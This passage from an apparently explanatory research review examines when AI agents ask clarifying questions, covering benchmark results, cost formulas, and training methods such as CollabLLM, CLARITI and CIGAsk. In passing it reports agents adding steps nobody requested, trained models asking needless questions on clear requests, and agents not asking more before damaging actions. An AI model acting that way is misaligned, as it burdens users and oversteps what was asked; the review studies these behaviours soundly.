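| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
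| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% about three quarters of the benefit was gone. In one task, the user wanted data in a format for spreadsheets, and agents that didn't know this produced another format. By the halfway point, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions and start again.

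The study's results don't support the general claim in its abstract that information arriving after the midpoint does more harm than never getting it. On SWE-Bench Pro, even information that arrived at 90% was clearly better than none. On MCP-Atlas, late information about the goal made almost no difference, and only late information about inputs looked harmful. Each row is based on 18–31 combinations of task and model, so some of the differences may be chance.

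Task length may explain part of the contrast. MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6–20 actions, so the message at 10% came after one or two actions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide for an agent whose job takes hundreds of steps. It makes more sense to ask before starting any work that depends on the answer.

Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, when the answer came at the 90% mark, 21.7% of the agent's earlier actions did not appear in the runs with full information, compared with none when it came at the 10% mark. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the waste, since some of the extra actions may have taught the agent something useful.

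In another 300 runs on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that the models asked too late about goals depends on the results from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the agents rarely succeeded even with full information, and the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference.

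### What asking costs

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking during a long job. The user has to switch attention from other work, the agent may have to wait for a reply, and too many questions can make the user lose confidence in the agent. The agent can spend less time waiting if it continues with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Dong and colleagues add loss of privacy, since an agent may have to ask about something sensitive, such as medical symptoms. In their experiments, they apply the same penalty to every question, but they acknowledge that the real burden on a person is more complicated.

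Users may also not know the answer, or may misunderstand the question. If an answer leads to the right action with probability r instead of always, asking beats acting only if:

r > p + c ÷ (G + L)

If the loss in the branch example is 50, r has to be above 0.82. A programmer who can't remember which branch was the failed experiment may not be that reliable, so the agent would do better to show them the date and author of the last change to each branch.

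Users don't always tell an agent the facts it lacks, even when they know them. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with notes that contained all the missing facts. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in only 7% of replies. Tests with such simulated users, including LHAW, may therefore overestimate how much an agent learns from each exchange.

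### Looking, stating an assumption and undoing

An agent can often find the answer without asking. If the history of the branches raises the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.95, the expected loss from a mistake falls from 15.6 to 3, and a question with a penalty of 5 is no longer worthwhile. Gulati and colleagues describe agents that had to query a customer database without knowing which table to use. The agents listed the tables and examined their columns until they found the right table. Searching wouldn't have worked in Tang and colleagues' tasks, where only the operator knew the missing facts.

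If the agent can't resolve an ambiguity by looking for more information, it can state its assumption and carry on. An agent preparing a quarterly report might say that it is using calendar quarters. The user doesn't have to reply if that is right, so this usually takes less of their time than a question. It works only if they read the message before a wrong assumption does any harm. A message saying that the agent has already deleted a branch comes too late, unless someone can restore the branch.

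The agent can also choose an action that is easy to undo, such as archiving the branch instead of deleting it. If the user notices every mistake, and correcting one costs k in total, acting first is better than asking when:

(1 − p) × k < c

With k = 10, the left side is 2.6, so the agent should archive A without asking, even though it should ask before permanently deleting A. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR adapts in this way. When users could easily correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often rated asking first as no better than answering and waiting for a correction.

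Correction worked less reliably in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks. Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which reduced the average loss from 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62, where 1 means the plan cannot be carried out. Three of the four models ended with a loss of 0.13 or less on the easy and medium tasks, but the loss stayed around 0.8 on most of the larger tasks after revision.

The user also has to notice the mistake. If the programmer notices only half of the wrongly archived branches, and each of the others still causes a loss of 50, the expected loss from acting first rises from 2.6 to 9.1. Asking is then better again, unless the agent can make its mistakes easier to spot, for example by naming the branch it archived and explaining how to restore it.

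## Can training make agents better at inferring what is meant?

A rule for when to ask doesn't help if training has taught the agent to guess. Developers train most assistants partly on human preferences. Raters rank several possible next replies in a conversation, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they preferred.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that training on raters' preferences discourages questions because raters judge only one reply at a time. Suppose a request mentions "football", and 60 of 100 raters have American football in mind while 40 have soccer. A reply that assumes American football gives 60 raters what they wanted, while a question gives nobody an answer yet. If those 60 choose the guess and the other 40 choose the question, the model learns to guess. But if raters could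 answer the question and see the model's next reply, the question could satisfy all 100.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues present it as speculation. Their experiments test only whether judging a question by the conversation it leads to produces better questions.

### Looking one turn ahead

Zhang and colleagues used search queries that several annotators had answered, and assumed that each distinct answer was the one a different user wanted. A model wrote six candidate questions and one direct answer for each query. Simulated users replied to each question, and another model then gave the final answers. Each question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

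The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing answers.

| Training | Share of queries with a question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 0% | 24.8 |
| Questions, no preference training | 100% | 31.5 |
| Questions, preferences over single replies | 100% | 30.9 |
| Questions, preferences over two turns | 100% | 36.5 |
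| Either, no preference training | 40% | 28.2 |
| Either, preferences over two turns | 57% | 29.1 |

Looking ahead clearly helped the model choose better questions, but it did much less to teach it when to ask. In a similar test, Llama 2's choice between asking and answering matched 53.7% of the time with people's labels of which queries were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model that always asks also has an unfair advantage in the table, because F1 doesn't count the user's time.

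The simulated users may have been too helpful as well. They already knew the answer, unlike a person asking a factual question. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give a hint. Such hints might partly explain why clarifying questions raised F1 from 31.2 to 42.9 even on unambiguous queries.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations:

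score = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + rating for engagement

λ sets the penalty for long conversations, and another language model gives the rating. A question can earn a high reward if it leads to a better result or saves the user from reading a long, wrong draft. In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model added steps nobody had requested, such as removing common words, while the trained one first asked which method the user wanted.

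The study compared Llama 3.1 8B after this training with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model's task performance was on average 18.5% better in relative terms. It solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13% of its code passed the tests, compared with 11%.

To test whether the habit of asking carried over to a new domain, Wu and colleagues gave questions about short passages to a version of the model trained only on coding. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. Both rates roughly tripled, so the training had mostly made the model more likely to ask without making it much better at recognizing when it needed to.

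### Training on clear and unclear requests

Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts helped davinci infer the intended feature in AmbiBench, but the model only had to output a label and couldn't ask clarifying questions. To learn when to ask, a model also needs examples of requests that are already clear.

In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) collected 1,012 vague tasks and 249 clear ones for training. People marked what was missing from each vague task and how important it was. In "locate the best yoga class in my city", for example, the city is essential, while the meaning of "best" matters less. One copy of GPT-4 then played a user and another played an assistant that could see these notes. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the resulting conversations.

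The trained model was right more than 85% of the time about whether a task was vague, but a model that called every task vague would have scored 88%, because 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague. A more informative result is that the trained model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used a closer pairing of two versions of the same request, much as CAST paired one robot scene with several instructions. They removed information from software bug reports. The full version of each report shows which facts are missing from the other, and so which questions could recover them. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

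CLARITI's reward has four equal parts. It favours questions that the bug report doesn't already answer, that are specific to the bug, that the user can probably answer, and that ask for the kinds of information most closely associated with success. Error messages had the strongest association, though the estimates were uncertain. A set of questions must pass each check before it can earn any reward for the next, because otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking about facts already in the bug report.

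The coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs when it had only the 250 incomplete reports, and 41.6% when it had the full reports. When it had the incomplete reports and answers to CLARITI's questions, it fixed 36.8%. With GPT-5's questions it fixed 35.6%, only three fewer bugs, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report and CLARITI asked 3.0. With questions from a model trained on example questions but without the reward, the agent fixed just 24.2%.

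By the study's measure, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that was missing from the short report but present in the full one. A real user might be able to answer some of the others, since people often know more than they write in a bug report.

### Rewarding questions only when needed

Rewards can easily train a model to ask too many questions. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from exam-style questions and listed what was missing. During training, the model earned up to 1 point for asking about the missing details and lost 2 points for answering too early. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5% on incomplete questions, and from 32.0% to 53.9% on an adapted version of QuestBench's maths problems.

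However, this reward does not favor answering a clear request immediately. On tasks from *Tell Me More!*, the original model answered all the clear ones directly, while the trained model did so for only 62.5%. The rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight such tasks, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results are hard to believe. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, scored 99.2% on complete medical exam questions, compared with 65.3% for the original model and 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to challenge false claims shouldn't add that much medical knowledge to a small model, so there may be a problem with the data or the scoring.

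Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models with separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, gives this bonus at the end of each conversation:

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking a clarifying question raises the bonus by 0.6 when the request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 when the request is clear. If a model assigns probability q to a request being ambiguous, asking therefore gives a higher expected bonus when 0.6q > 0.3(1 − q), or when q is above one third. Users who dislike interruptions might prefer a higher threshold.

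The reward for what to ask measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates these probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. In one example, a user asked about a company's operating loss, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" only got the user to repeat the request, so that question would earn almost nothing. "Which period are you asking about?" prompted the user to give the year, which led to the right figure.

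Both the bonus and the gain mattered in tests on 1,952 questions about financial documents. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the gain, it still asked about most ambiguous questions, but its final answers were less accurate. With both, Qwen2.5-7B asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones.

About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The same method applied to Gemma-2-9B gave rates of 81.3% and 3.1%, which would make about one in six unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the difference may come from the model or from chance.

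They also tested the trained Qwen model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't seen in training. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, which they interpret as restraint. But the second set was Natural Questions, and Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of its queries ambiguous, so the model may have asked too rarely there.

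### From simulated users to real ones

All these methods train agents with simulated users, which are inexpensive and can be used for as long as needed. But simulated users tend to be cooperative and clear, while real people may explain things confusingly or hold back information, as some did in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

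| Comparison | Share of choices won by the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with human-like simulator, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with human-like simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% |

Training with the role-player greatly raised the assistant's scores with the role-player itself but brought no detectable benefit with real people. Larger role-players didn't produce significantly better assistants on a benchmark of real users' requests, but a larger human-like simulator did.

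This raises doubts about CollabLLM, which was also trained with a role-playing simulated user. Yet in Wu and colleagues' own study, in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. The two studies used different models and rewards, and CollabLLM's simulated user had instructions to imitate typical user behaviour. Training with a role-player can therefore help, but a high score with simulated users is poor evidence that it has helped real users.

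Both studies measured how much people liked the help they got with writing. A reply can be more pleasant or better organised even if the assistant is no better at inferring what the person meant. One CollabLLM user also complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

CIGAsk also depends on its simulator. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the trained assistant asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. The smaller model's reply matched the user's supposed intention in only one of eight cases checked. When the reply was wrong, a useful question earned little reward.

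### Remembering the user

An agent can also learn about one person without any change to its weights, by keeping notes or records of earlier sessions. In *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 office and research tasks, each of five simulated users works with an agent over 20 sessions. The requests leave out needs that the agent could discover, such as a file format the user chose weeks earlier. The agent gets credit for meeting a need unprompted or asking about it. Otherwise, the simulated user eventually mentions it.

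GPT-5.4 did best, handling 67.0% of the unstated needs in one of these two ways. To measure how much memory helped, the researchers removed the earlier sessions from groups of related tasks and ran only the last task.

| Model | With earlier sessions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.9% | 52.1% |

The agents' scores for completing the tasks fell by only 2.5 points on average, because the user supplied whatever the agents missed. Memory mainly saved the user from explaining things again. The researchers designed these tasks to depend on earlier sessions, so memory would probably help less with an ordinary mix of requests.

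Memory can also mislead an agent when the user's preferences change. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a user's preferred format changes between one session and the next. If the agent last saw the preference ten sessions ago, the chance that it hasn't changed since is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With the payoffs in the branch example, the agent should ask below 92% confidence when a mistake loses 50, but only below 67% when it loses 5. At 82%, it should therefore check the old preference before a step where a mistake would do a lot of damage, and apply it without asking when the work is easy to redo.

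An agent that treats its notes as permanent facts won't make this distinction. It may also never find out that a note is outdated, because a user who gets the wrong format may convert the file without complaining. The agent can reduce this risk by recording when it learned each preference and mentioning the ones it uses, for example "I've made slides, as you asked in March".

### What developers ask of their models

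In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The February 2025 version also had a guideline to state assumptions, which Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the defaults.

Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in training, but warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

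The aims in these documents leave a lot open. For example, an agent that asks for clarification when it is less than 67% confident of what is meant and one that asks when it is less than 92% confident could both count as asking "as appropriate".

How often agents ask also depends on the harness and the prompt, as UnderSpecBench and LHAW showed. Most of the requests in those tests were deliberately incomplete, so the rates don't measure how often agents ask in everyday use.

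An agent that followed OpenAI's rule would ask more often when a wrong guess could do widespread damage. The agents in UnderSpecBench, two of which used an OpenAI model, didn't consistently do so.
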